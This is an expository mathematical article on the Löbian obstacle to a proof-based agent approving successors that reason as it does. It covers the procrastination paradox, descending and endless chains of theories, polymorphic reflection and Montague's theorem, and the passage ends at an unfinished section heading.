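Mathematicians can use a theory without proving that it is sound, but a machine whose rules let it act only on proofs cannot. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how such a machine could approve a successor, or a rewritten version of itself, that reasons in the same way. The obvious way to justify this is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same theory, the machine would have to prove its own theory sound, which it cannot do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem.

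### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a small model of the problem. It starts from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's proposal to treat an agent as part of its environment. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, the agent assumes that its future versions will keep maximising expected utility. An agent that is part of its environment has to work out what its future versions will do, as it would for any other object, but it can assess a complete redesign of itself the same way it assesses leaving its code alone.

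In the model, the agent makes one observation o and then takes one action a, each from a finite set. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking a after observing o, a number between 0 and 1. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory and never has to calculate its value.

A fallback policy f supplies a default action f(o), such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, looks for something better. It may be very clever, and the designers do not fully trust it. Along with an action a, it must supply a formal proof, in some theory S, of the target theorem

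EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

The agent checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. S might be ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice.

The agent takes either the fallback action or one that S proves to be at least as good. So if the theorems of S are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is.

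MIRI's *New report*, a 2015 summary of later work by Fallenstein and Soares, says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but that proof is the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares add that formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, even if it is a poor one for reasoning about the physical world.

### Handing over to a successor

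Suppose now that action a replaces the agent with a successor of the same design. The successor has its own suggester, a fallback policy f′ and a theory S′. Let π′(o′) be the action it takes after observing o′, and let EU′ be expected utility at that later point. Write φ(o′, a′) for the successor's target formula, EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)). The first agent wants to prove in S that handing over is at least as good as its own fallback action. The argument runs as follows:

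1. S proves that EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, π′(o′)) over the observations the successor might make, weighted by their probabilities. (The average also includes a term for the chance that the successor stops working as a device that observes and then acts.)
2. S proves that if the successor always took its own fallback action, this average would be at least EU(o, f(o)).
3. By examining the successor's code, S proves that for every o′, either the successor takes its fallback action or S′ proves φ(o′, π′(o′)).
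4. S proves that for every o′ and a′, if S′ proves φ(o′, a′), then φ(o′, a′).
5. From steps 3 and 4, S proves that for every o′, the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback action.
6. With steps 1 and 2, this gives EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), which is the target theorem for handing over.

For example, suppose that doing nothing now is worth 0.5 and that the successor will make one of two equally likely observations. If its fallback actions in the two cases are worth 0.4 and 0.6, they average 0.5. A successor that departs from them only for actions at least as good is therefore also worth at least 0.5. The first agent can conclude this without knowing what the successor will do.

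Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about the world, and step 3 is a routine fact about a program. Step 4 requires that whatever the successor proves is true. When we argued that the design is safe, we informally assumed that the theorems of S are true, and now the agent has to prove the same of S′.

### Why the agent wants a single predicate

An agent could avoid step 4 if it could predict and check each of its successor's decisions in advance. But there is little point in building a successor whose every decision is predictable. MIRI points out that an agent that could foresee in detail what its smarter successors will do would already be as smart as they are. This is called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent must therefore reason about its successor in general terms, which means making claims about all the successor's possible conclusions at once.

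*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds the same requirement into its definition of trust, under which one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance and a specified range of possible modifications. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. The paper applies the definition to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and to AI systems whose human operators want to modify them. Because of Löb's theorem, it studies agents that maximise expected utility instead of agents that search for proofs.

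In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, the successor's conclusions all have the same form and differ only in the observation and the action, which can be coded as numbers. Step 4 is therefore one instance of uniform reflection for S′, with φ as the formula, and it needs no truth predicate. Because there are finitely many observations and actions, a long but finite list of instances of local reflection would also be enough.

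This works because the first agent knows the successor's target formula. If the successor could instead set its own targets, or were an assistant free to report any theorem it finds useful, the first agent would need a reflection instance for every formula the successor might use. A proof can contain only finitely many instances. If these formulas have limited complexity, a partial truth predicate can cover them. Otherwise the agent needs the single sentence "everything S′ proves is true", which requires a truth predicate for the language of S′. Tarski's theorem rules out such a predicate if the successor uses the same language as the agent.

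### The Löbian obstacle

If the successor uses the same theory, which is the natural choice, then S′ is S, and S must contain uniform reflection for itself. Any extension of ZFC that does so is inconsistent, like the theory U described earlier.

Restricting step 4 to the one formula φ that the argument needs does not avoid the problem. If S proves "for all o′ and a′, φ(o′, a′)", then it proves each φ(o′, a′), and step 4 gives φ(o′, a′) for every pair. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves the conditional "if S proves 'for all o′ and a′, φ(o′, a′)', then for all o′ and a′, φ(o′, a′)". By Löb's theorem, S then proves the general statement outright, without needing to know what the successor has proved. The general statement means that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, whatever the successor observes. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the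 successor's fallback policy would then be the worst of all possible policies.

The obstacle also affects Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves only after proving the rewrite is an improvement. In the model's terms, a Gödel machine's fallback policy is to remain a Gödel machine. It cannot prove that a new machine with the same theory is consistent, so it cannot approve one by the argument above.

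A second difficulty arises when the machine compares a rewrite with the fallback of carrying on unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out finding a contradiction later if it carries on. Since anything can be proved from a contradiction, it could then approve any policy, including the best one available. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

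The obstacle blocks a general argument for trusting a successor, but an agent can sometimes reach the same conclusion in another way. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes an endless sequence of agents that all reason in PA. Each can continue, quit or explode. Continuing passes the decision to the next agent and is the best choice unless a later agent will explode, in which case quitting is better. Each agent goes through a list of claims about the payoffs of actions and takes the action in the first claim it proves.

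Suppose the next agent's list begins with a false claim in favour of exploding. PA proves this claim only if PA is inconsistent, so the next agent will not explode. But the current agent cannot prove that the next agent will not explode, because such a proof would show that PA is consistent. So it cannot prove that continuing is safe, and it quits.

Agents can trust their successors if every agent's list begins with the correct claim about continuing. If PA proves that all the agents continue, then it proves that claim for each of them, so each agent's first search succeeds and they do all continue. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that all the agents continue, then they all continue". By Löb's theorem, which caused the earlier problem, PA then proves that they all continue. However, the result depends on the order of the list. An agent that has to consider another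 action first will in general fail to trust its successors, so the designers must have put the right answer at the top.

### Four things an agent can prove without being able to act

Weaver separates the Löbian obstacle into four cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A machine M reasons in a theory S and may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. In each case, M has proved something other than A that seems good enough.

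| Weaver's name for the case | What M has proved | Does it help if M may also act on "S proves A"? |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | An assistant that reasons in S has proved A | Yes |
| Reflective trust | S proves A, although the proof is too long to write out | Yes |
| Reflectively coherent trust | For every n, S proves B(n), where A is "for all n, B(n)" | No |
| Disjunctive trust | Either A, or S proves A | No |

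In the first case, M built the assistant and knows exactly how it works. When the assistant reports a proof of A, M learns that A is provable in S but cannot infer that A is true. M has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though M already knows the check will succeed.

In the second case even this is impractical. M may have a short proof that a certain procedure would produce a proof of A, but not enough time to run the procedure. M then cannot act on its own future reasoning, just as it cannot act on its assistant's.

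Weaver repairs both cases by changing the rules for acting. If proving A permits the action, then proving "S proves A" should permit it as well. M still cannot infer A, but it no longer has to do so before acting. The designers can grant this permission because they believe that S is sound.

The wider permission does not cover the third case. It would apply if M had proved that S proves "for all n, B(n)", but M has proved only that S proves each B(n) separately, and S may have no proof of the general statement. For example, as we saw earlier, S proves that it proves each instance of Con(S), but it does not prove Con(S) itself. Checking longer proofs would help M in the second case, but not in this one.

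In the fourth case, which Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, M knows that one of two statements holds, and either would permit the action. M does not know which, so it has proved neither. Letting M also act on "S proves that S proves A", and so on, does not help. One could permit M to act on this disjunction, but more complicated combinations would need their own permissions.

M also can't solve the problem by deleting every "S proves" from a theorem and acting if the remaining sentence permits it, because deletion can turn a truth into a falsehood. For example, PA proves that if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1. After deletion this becomes "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

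A typed truth predicate helps only with proofs from a lower level. If M reasons in RT_1 and has proved "A, or PA proves A" for an arithmetical sentence A, it can infer A, because RT_1 proves that PA is sound. But M's own proofs are now in RT_1, so it may instead prove "A, or RT_1 proves A". That proof of A could use T_0, and RT_1 cannot prove that all such proofs are sound.

Handing control to a successor is harder than any of the four cases, where M only has to decide whether a particular judgement permits a particular action. An agent that lets a successor act on its own must accept every judgement the successor might make. Weaver notes that the first agent can avoid this by letting the second only prove theorems and taking all the actions itself. The permission to act on provability then covers everything the second agent reports, but the first agent remains in charge permanently. For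 a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

### Counting down

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects that the problem arises only if we ignore the beliefs an agent holds about its logic from outside that logic. An agent that relies on its proofs already expects their conclusions to hold in its environment. It should expect the same of a proof in that logic from any other source, even though the logic cannot prove this expectation correct. A reply to the post points out that an agent with this extra belief is using a larger system, which includes the belief that the original logic is sound but no corresponding belief about itself. The agent can therefore rely on others that use the original logic, but not on others that use the larger system.

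Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered what happens when we repeat this step. Let S_0 be ZFC, and let S_(n+1) be S_n with uniform reflection for S_n added as axioms. (Both they and Fallenstein and Soares call these theories T_n, but here T_n already stands for a truth predicate.) If ZFC plus the axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists is consistent, as is commonly assumed in set theory, then all these theories are consistent.

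An agent that reasons in S_7 can approve a successor that reasons in S_6. Step 4 of the argument asks for uniform reflection for the successor's theory, and S_7 has this among its axioms. The successor can approve a further successor in S_5, and so on:

S_7 → S_6 → S_5 → S_4 → S_3 → S_2 → S_1 → S_0

After seven rewrites the agent reasons in plain ZFC and can no longer use this argument to approve a successor in ZFC. It could still approve one in a much weaker theory, such as PA, but this only continues the descent into weaker theories.

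The same countdown occurs in the typed truth hierarchy over PA. An agent in RT_7 can prove, as a single sentence containing T_6, that every theorem of RT_6 is true, so it can approve a successor in RT_6 without knowing which formulas the successor will use as targets. The successor's language lacks T_6, so the successor can express this kind of trust only in agents at level 5 or below. After seven rewrites the agent is back at PA, which has no truth predicate.

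Each time the agent rewrote itself to improve something else, it would also lose some of its ability to prove theorems, because every level proves theorems about numbers that the level below cannot.

Starting at a transfinite level does not prevent this. An agent at level ω can approve a successor at any finite level, such as a million, but it has to choose a specific one. RT_ω does not prove that all the finite levels are consistent, so the agent cannot approve a successor described only as "working at some finite level, to be settled later". Its first rewrite takes it to a particular level n, after which at most n rewrites remain.

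An agent at level ω + ω is in a similar position. Its first rewrite takes it at best to ω + n for some finite n. After at most n more rewrites it is at ω or below, and from ω the next rewrite takes it to a finite level. In general, the levels of successive agents form a descending sequence of ordinals, and every such sequence is finite. A higher starting level gives the agent more freedom to delay choosing the number of rewrites, but no level, not even Γ_0, allows an endless series.

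A designer could start with S_n for an n larger than the number of rewrites any machine will ever make. The theory would have a short description, and the higher starting level would require no new assumption, because the one about inaccessible cardinals covers every n at once. In practice, the limit on the number of rewrites therefore seems less troubling than the requirement that each successor use a weaker theory. An agent in S_7 can approve an agent in S_6, but it cannot approve an exact copy of itself. Leaving its own code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so the agent cannot justify that choice by appealing to the soundness of its own future proofs.

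The countdown also shows that the obstacle applies only to successors whose theory is as strong as the agent's own. An agent in S_7 can prove without approximation that a successor in S_6 meets its standard. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the obstacle more broadly, as ruling out full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

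### The procrastination paradox

An argument that Yudkowsky published in 2013 shows what can go wrong if an agent is given full trust in itself, even by a method that avoids outright inconsistency. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find an argument that the button will be pressed later. Because it trusts its next version's arguments, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

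Fallenstein and Soares derive this from the model above. Pressing has utility 1 and is the fallback action. Let d be the action the agent's policy selects. Waiting has the same utility as d, because the agent will face the same choice again. Suppose S has uniform reflection for itself.

1. By examining the agent's code, S proves that either d is to press the button, or S proves that d has utility at least 1.
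2. In the first case d has utility 1. In the second, self-trust gives the same lower bound. So S proves that d has utility at least 1.
3. Since waiting has the same utility as d, S proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing.

Step 3 is the target theorem for waiting, so a suggester can submit this proof and the agent will accept it. We already know that this S is inconsistent and proves every target theorem, but the argument does not use a contradiction, and each step seems reasonable. Fallenstein and Soares stress that the argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning. Other versions of it defeat two proposals for avoiding the Löbian obstacle, one of which replaces proofs with probabilities.

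An agent that reasons in plain ZFC presses the button if ZFC is sound. It would wait only if it had a proof that waiting leads to the button being pressed. The same would be true at every later step, so the button would never be pressed and ZFC would have proved a falsehood. The agent acts because it cannot trust itself, so Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

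The countdown also ensures that the button is pressed, though possibly late. An agent in S_7 can wait, because it can prove that leaving the choice to a successor in S_6 is at least as good as pressing now. That successor can wait too, and so on, but after at most seven delays the agent reasons in ZFC and presses the button.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the paradox to an endless sequence of logical systems, each of which treats the next one as sound. A commenter on the post compares the agents' reasoning to a proof by induction with an inductive step but no base case. If the sequence of successors must end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a countdown, the last agent cannot pass the task on.

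The post also gives a version without proofs. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even when that program consults the oracle. Suppose each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it, and may do as it likes otherwise. Let p_i be the probability that agent i or a later one presses the button. If p_i were below 1, the probability for the later agents alone would also be below 1. Agent i would then have to press, which would make p_i equal to 1. So every p_i is 1, which leaves each agent free to wait. The oracle's answers remain consistent with the rules even if nobody ever presses, in which case every agent is wrongly certain that the button will be pressed.

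One commenter on the post doubts that the paradox matters, because many methods of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems, and such problems seem unlikely to arise. The usual answer is that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal account without this insight leaves out something about sound reasoning, which makes its verdicts in other cases harder to rely on. Another suggestion is to consider only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, as when rewards lose value over time. An agent with such a goal has a reason not to wait indefinitely. This restriction would exclude the button problem as described, because pressing the button after a billion steps is as good as pressing it now.

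An agent therefore needs enough trust to approve successors as strong as itself, but not so much that it can rely on them to do everything it puts off. *Vingean Reflection* reports that constructions such as model polymorphism now meet both requirements, but it still lists naturalistic trust, Weaver's first case, among the unsolved problems.

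## Can an endless chain of theories each vouch for the next?

An agent that moves down the levels RT_α runs out of levels after finitely many rewrites. If instead theory 0 vouched for theory 1, theory 1 for theory 2, and so on, the agent would never reach a last theory. Logicians have built chains like this, but each theory in them can prove only a limited amount about the next.

### Truth predicates without a lowest level

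In 1975 Kripke remarked that one can construct an endless series of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next, and wondered whether paradoxes could arise in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* credits Visser's theory of 1989 with answering this. The theory adds predicates T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on to PA, together with the T-sentence

T_n(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ whose truth predicates all have numbers higher than n. This reverses the usual order, so T_0 is now the predicate with the widest range. A liar sentence built with T_n still causes no trouble, because T_n has no T-sentence for it.

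The theory is consistent. A proof uses only finitely many T-sentences, so the predicates in them include a highest-numbered one, T_N. We can interpret T_N as truth for arithmetic, T_(N−1) as truth for arithmetic with T_N, and so on down to T_0. All the T-sentences in the proof are then true of the ordinary numbers, so any arithmetical conclusion is true.

However, as mentioned earlier, no single interpretation over the ordinary numbers makes all the T-sentences true. To see why, we can use a construction like the diagonal lemma to write down sentences Y_0, Y_1, Y_2 and so on, where Y_n is

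for every m > n, not T_(n+1)(⌜Y_m⌝).

The only truth predicate in Y_m is T_(m+1), so T_(n+1) has a T-sentence for every Y_m with m > n. Now suppose the variables range over only the ordinary numbers.

1. By the T-sentences, Y_n holds if and only if every later Y_m fails.
2. Suppose some Y_n holds. Then Y_(n+1) fails, and so does everything after it. But if everything after Y_(n+1) fails, Y_(n+1) holds, which is a contradiction.
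3. So every Y_n fails. In particular, everything after Y_0 fails, so Y_0 holds, which is again a contradiction.

Visser (2019), in *Enayat Theories*, points out that the 1989 argument becomes Yablo's paradox if we drop the subscripts. Stephen Yablo's 1985 version is an infinite list of sentences, each of which reads "all the later sentences on this list are untrue".

Step 1 uses infinitely many T-sentences at once, which no proof can do. In a nonstandard structure, Y_0 can fail because T_1 holds of Y_a for some nonstandard number a, and no T-sentence covers that case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same situation for Yablo's list. Ketland proved that having a separate principle for each sentence is consistent, but a single principle covering all of them leads to a contradiction.

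The typed hierarchy has axioms of the second kind. Suppose we give the reversed predicates the truth axioms of RT_α, including the agreement axiom for all levels at once. T_0 applies to every Y_n, and the axioms imply one general sentence: for all n, T_0(⌜Y_n⌝) if and only if, for every m > n, not T_0(⌜Y_m⌝). Steps 2 and 3 then become a proof of a contradiction inside the theory. So a hierarchy without a lowest level can have the T-sentences, but not the axioms we used to prove that each level is sound.

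### Chains of consistency proofs

Haim Gaifman asked whether a computable sequence of consistent theories could be such that each proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found the answer, which Łełyk and Walsh state in two parts:

- There is a computable sequence of sound theories C_0, C_1, C_2 and so on, all containing PA, in which each C_n proves Con(C_(n+1)).
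- There is no computably enumerable sequence of consistent theories containing PA for which PA proves the general statement "for every n, C_n proves Con(C_(n+1))". (A sequence is computably enumerable if a program can list the axioms of all its theories.)

The second part follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA does prove the general statement, and let σ be the sentence "every C_n is inconsistent".

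1. If PA proves σ, then each C_n proves that C_(n+1) is inconsistent, because C_n contains PA.
2. Each C_n also proves that C_(n+1) is consistent. So each C_n is inconsistent, which is what σ states.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves σ, then σ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves σ.

Since PA is sound, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

To build a chain, we therefore need a fact that PA can check for each number but cannot prove for all numbers. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, written after a workshop in December 2013, uses the consistency of set theory. The theory F_n is PA with one extra axiom:

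if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then F_(n+1) is consistent.

The definition looks circular because each theory mentions the next. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon reports a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this type.

If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify the "if" part of the axiom for any particular n, so F_n proves Con(F_(n+1)). PA cannot do this for all n at once, because that would prove ZFC consistent. We still have to show that the theories are consistent.

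1. Work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction.
2. The extra axiom of F_n then has a false "if" part, so F_n proves the same theorems as PA. F_(n−1) amounts to PA plus Con(PA), F_(n−2) to PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on down to F_0. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
3. So ZFC proves that if F_0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
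4. Now suppose that F_0 really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this, so by step 3 it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, F_0 is too. If F_1 were inconsistent, F_0 would prove both that F_1 is inconsistent and Con(F_1), which would make F_0 inconsistent. F_1 is therefore consistent, and the same argument applies to each later theory in turn. The extra axioms are therefore all true, and every F_n is sound.

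A contradiction in ZFC would turn the chain into an ordinary countdown that ends at PA. Without one, the chain has no end.

The same device works with stronger axioms. In 1988 Visser constructed a chain in which each theory C_n has uniform reflection for C_(n+1) as axioms, unless some number up to n codes a contradiction in set theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used a similar sequence in 2013. The theories in both sequences are consistent, but Fallenstein notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's are unsound, and Łełyk and Walsh say that Visser's are not even 1-consistent. The post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries the device on reversed T-sentences. A commenter shows that a version of the theory is consistent if ZFC is, but the post uses Yablo's sentences to argue that such a theory is also unsound.

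### How much each theory can prove about the next

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that there are infinite computable chains of 1-consistent theories (those consistent with every true Π_1 sentence) in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent. They also proved that no such chain exists for 2-consistency.

For the negative result, let δ be the sentence "some program lists an endless sequence of theories in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is 2-consistent". All the theories contain a weak base theory of arithmetic. We show that the base theory with δ added proves its own consistency.

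1. Assume δ, and remove the first theory, C_0, from the list. Each theory on the shortened list proves the next one 2-consistent. This is a true Π_2 sentence, because it means that for every place on the list there is a proof of a certain kind.
2. C_0 is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with that sentence.
3. C_0 also proves that C_1, the first theory on the shortened list, is 2-consistent. Together with the sentence from step 1, this implies δ. So C_0 is consistent with δ, and the base theory is too.

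The base theory with δ added is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so δ is false. The argument fails at step 2 for 1-consistency, because a 1-consistent theory may be inconsistent with a true Π_2 sentence.

The chain for 1-consistency relies on nonstandard numbers. Let IΣ_2 be PA with induction only for Σ_2 formulas. The nth theory in the chain has an axiom stating that some number p codes a proof in IΣ_2 of a false Σ_1 sentence, and that adding 1-consistency statements to the base theory p − n times in succession gives a 1-consistent theory. No ordinary number codes such a proof, and the base theory can prove this for each one individually. So p must be nonstandard, and p − n is above 0 for every ordinary number n. Each theory can then prove that the next one, which has one fewer round of additions, is 1-consistent.

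The axioms of this chain are false, although they have no false Π_2 consequences. If we start from a sound theory, a later construction by Łełyk and Walsh gives a chain of sound theories, because it adds to each theory only the true statement that the next is 1-consistent.

Sound theories are 2-consistent. Global reflection for a theory, the statement that everything provable in it is true, implies that the theory is 2-consistent. So in a computably enumerable chain of sound theories, not every theory can prove global reflection for the next.

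Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether a chain for 2-consistency could exist if the sequence were not computable, for example if computing it required a solution to the halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence.

If the formula picks out the axioms of each theory directly, some Π_1 formula describes a chain for 2-consistency, but no Σ_1 formula does. If the formula instead assigns each place in the chain a program that lists the axioms, some Π_2 formula describes a chain, but no Σ_2 formula does. Anything computable from a solution to the halting problem has a Σ_2 definition, so one is enough for the first kind of description but not for the second. For m-consistency with larger m, the same results hold with Π_(m−1) and Σ_(m−1) in the first case and Π_m and Σ_m in the second.

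These results assume that each theory refers to the next through the formula, proving that "whatever program comes next" lists an m-consistent theory. A theory might instead refer to the next program directly, by its code, and prove the same thing about it. When m is at least 2, there is still no chain with a Σ_m description, provided each theory proves that the formula assigns some program to the next place. Łełyk and Walsh leave open whether such a chain exists without this condition.

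Their positive results use set theory to adapt the device. The definition now depends on whether a small number codes a proof, in a suitable strong theory, of a false Σ_m sentence, rather than on whether it codes a contradiction. When m is at least 2, no program can decide this in general, so a machine's designers could not use these definitions to work out which theory its successor should have.

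No endless chain exists, computable or not, if each theory must prove even more about the next, namely that all its Π¹_1 theorems are true. A Π¹_1 sentence begins "for every set of numbers X" and continues with a condition that does not quantify over sets. This result, from Pakhomov and Walsh, covers theories that contain ACA_0 and whose Π¹_1 theorems are all true. We can therefore rank these theories by ordinals, and for those that contain ACA_0⁺, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) connects such results to the observation that the theories mathematicians use seem to be well-ordered by strength. Descending sequences either have complex definitions or contain unsound theories.

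### Which goals an agent can pass down the chain

Suppose an agent reasons in F_0, its successor in F_1, and so on. Suppose also that F_(n+1) proves a Π_1 sentence, which has the form "at every time t, B(t)", where a calculation settles each B(t). F_n proves that F_(n+1) is consistent, and the Π_1 theorems of a consistent theory are true, so an agent in F_n can conclude that the sentence is true. So for goals of this form, every agent can approve a successor, and there is no limit on the number of rewrites.

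Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". It has the right form if a bounded calculation can settle whether the world has survived up to time t. Other goals require each theory to prove more about the next:

| Goal | Form | What each theory must prove about the next | Is there a computably enumerable chain of sound theories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is never destroyed | At every time, a checkable condition holds | Consistency | Yes |
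| The button gets pressed | At some time, a checkable condition holds | 1-consistency | Yes |
| Every request gets an answer | For every request, there is a time at which a checkable condition holds | 1-consistency | Yes |
| The machine eventually stops making errors | From some time on, a checkable condition always holds | 2-consistency | No |

The theories F_n cover only the first row. Each adds a true Π_1 sentence to PA, and Łełyk and Walsh cite a known result that no such theory proves even that PA is 1-consistent.

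A chain for 1-consistency would also cover the button, but it would not bring back the procrastination paradox. If a 1-consistent theory proves that the button gets pressed at some time, then it does get pressed, assuming that a finite calculation settles what each agent does. So if every agent waits only when it has such a proof, some agent must fail to find one in time and press the button.

Fallenstein and Soares show that some goals fit the first row once we rewrite them. Suppose that each reward is between 0 and 1 and that later rewards count for less, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent wants to show that an action's total weighted reward is at least that of its fallback action. This is true exactly when, for every pair of times s and t, the action's weighted reward up to time s plus all the weight remaining after s is at least the fallback action's weighted reward up to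 time t. After three steps, the remaining weight is 1/8. A calculation can check the condition for any given s and t if the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable rational numbers.

The theories get weaker along the chain, since F_n proves Con(F_(n+1)) and F_(n+1) does not. But they all contain PA, so no successor is weaker than PA. Fallenstein also points out that their proof-theoretic ordinals never increase along the chain, so they can decrease only finitely many times. From some point on, all the agents have the same strength by this measure.

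### Making the level a variable

Another approach lets every agent use the same theory, with the level as an unspecified number in it. One version, parametric polymorphism, adds a constant k to PA. In programming, polymorphic code works for many types of data, and here a single proof works for every value of k. For each formula φ, the resulting theory P has the axiom

for all v, if k > 0 and P proves φ(k, v), then φ(k − 1, v).

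P refers to itself, as the inconsistent theory U did, but the conclusion is about k − 1 instead of k. By induction, the axioms are true whatever natural number k stands for. They hold trivially when k is 0. If they are true when k is n, then so is everything P proves, which makes the axioms true when k is n + 1.

Suppose we want a machine that stays safe through any number of updates. Let Safe(k, v) mean that program v and the programs that replace it behave safely through k updates. The machine installs v only if it has a proof in P of Safe(k, v). We can check directly that the machine behaves safely until its first update, which covers k = 0. If k > 0, the axiom shows that any program v it installs satisfies Safe(k − 1, v), so the machine is safe through k updates. This argument is a proof in P, so a successor with the same design can meet the same requirement.

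The case k = 0 also rules out procrastination. If the goal is to press the button within k updates, an agent that always waits fails when k = 0, and the proof fails in that case too.

Model polymorphism uses a similar variable, but ties it to assumptions about very large sets. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), implemented it in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), whose variables can range over functions and sets. They prove theorems in an outer copy of the logic and describe an inner copy within it. Earlier work in HOL4 had established that whatever the inner logic proves is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar add software that builds a model matching the outer logic and proves, for a given sentence, that it is true in the model if and only if it holds in the outer logic.

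Such a model needs a collection of objects larger than almost everything else in the outer logic. The construction therefore assumes that one type, μ, has the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that we cannot reach from smaller sets by forming all their subsets or by taking the union of a smaller number of smaller sets. Under that assumption, if the inner logic proves a sentence that doesn't mention μ, the sentence is true.

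This principle works only once, because the proof in the inner logic cannot make the same assumption. To repeat it, Fallenstein and Kumar define a condition LCA(t), which means, roughly, that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. They then prove a reflection principle in which t is a variable:

if the inner logic proves "for all t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v)", then for all t, if LCA(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

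Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that checks proofs. It installs an update v only if it has a proof of the quoted sentence. If LCA(t + 1) holds, every update the system installs is safe through t further updates, so the system is safe through t + 1. The principle requires one more inaccessible cardinal than the proof it relies on, but an update has one fewer future update to cover than the system that installs it, so the two changes cancel. The system therefore satisfies the condition it imposes on its updates, and the updates can use the same argument.

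The system's proof that it is safe assumes LCA(t). Its designers have to assume LCA(t) for every t to conclude that it is safe through any number of updates. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this assumption follows from the much stronger one that there is a Mahlo cardinal, which set theorists often study. By 2015 they had built the software for proving these principles and planned to apply it to a working self-modifying system.

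Both kinds of polymorphism depend on a goal that includes the number of updates remaining. If an assistant that reasons in P proves a sentence φ that does not mention k, the axiom gives only "if k > 0, then φ". P cannot prove k > 0, because k may be 0. If P did prove it, the axiom would also let P prove its own consistency.

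## What other single predicate of self-trust could an agent use?

Model polymorphism works only for goals that include a count of the remaining updates. To endorse all its conclusions, an agent needs a single predicate K that covers them all, including conclusions about K itself. K could mean "true", "provable", "known", "assertible" or "certain". In 1963 Richard Montague proved a theorem that limits all these choices.

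### Montague's theorem

Let S be a theory that contains PA and has K in its language, and write K(φ) for K(⌜φ⌝). Two properties seem reasonable for a predicate of self-trust:

- Release: S proves "if K(φ), then φ" for every sentence φ.
- Necessitation: whenever S proves φ, it also proves K(φ).

No consistent theory has both.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D for which S proves D ↔ not K(D).
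2. By release, S proves "if K(D), then D". With step 1 this gives "if K(D), then not K(D)", so S proves not K(D).
3. By step 1, S proves D.
4. By necessitation, S proves K(D), which contradicts step 2.

Halbach's argument that no theory proves all of local reflection for itself is the special case where K means "provable in S". Weaver (2025), in *A Formal System for Reasoning about Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness*, applies the argument to the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". He points out that it does not use the law of excluded middle, by which every sentence either holds or fails, so dropping that law alone does not block the argument.

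A typed truth predicate T_n satisfies release, "if T_n(φ), then φ", for every sentence φ. The T-sentences give this for φ in L_n, and for any other φ the range axiom rules out T_n(φ), so the conditional is trivially true. Necessitation fails, because RT_(n+1) proves the typed liar λ_n and also proves that T_n does not hold of it. The untyped theory FS has necessitation but not release, since it allows φ to be inferred from T(φ) only when T(φ) is a theorem.

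### Assertibility

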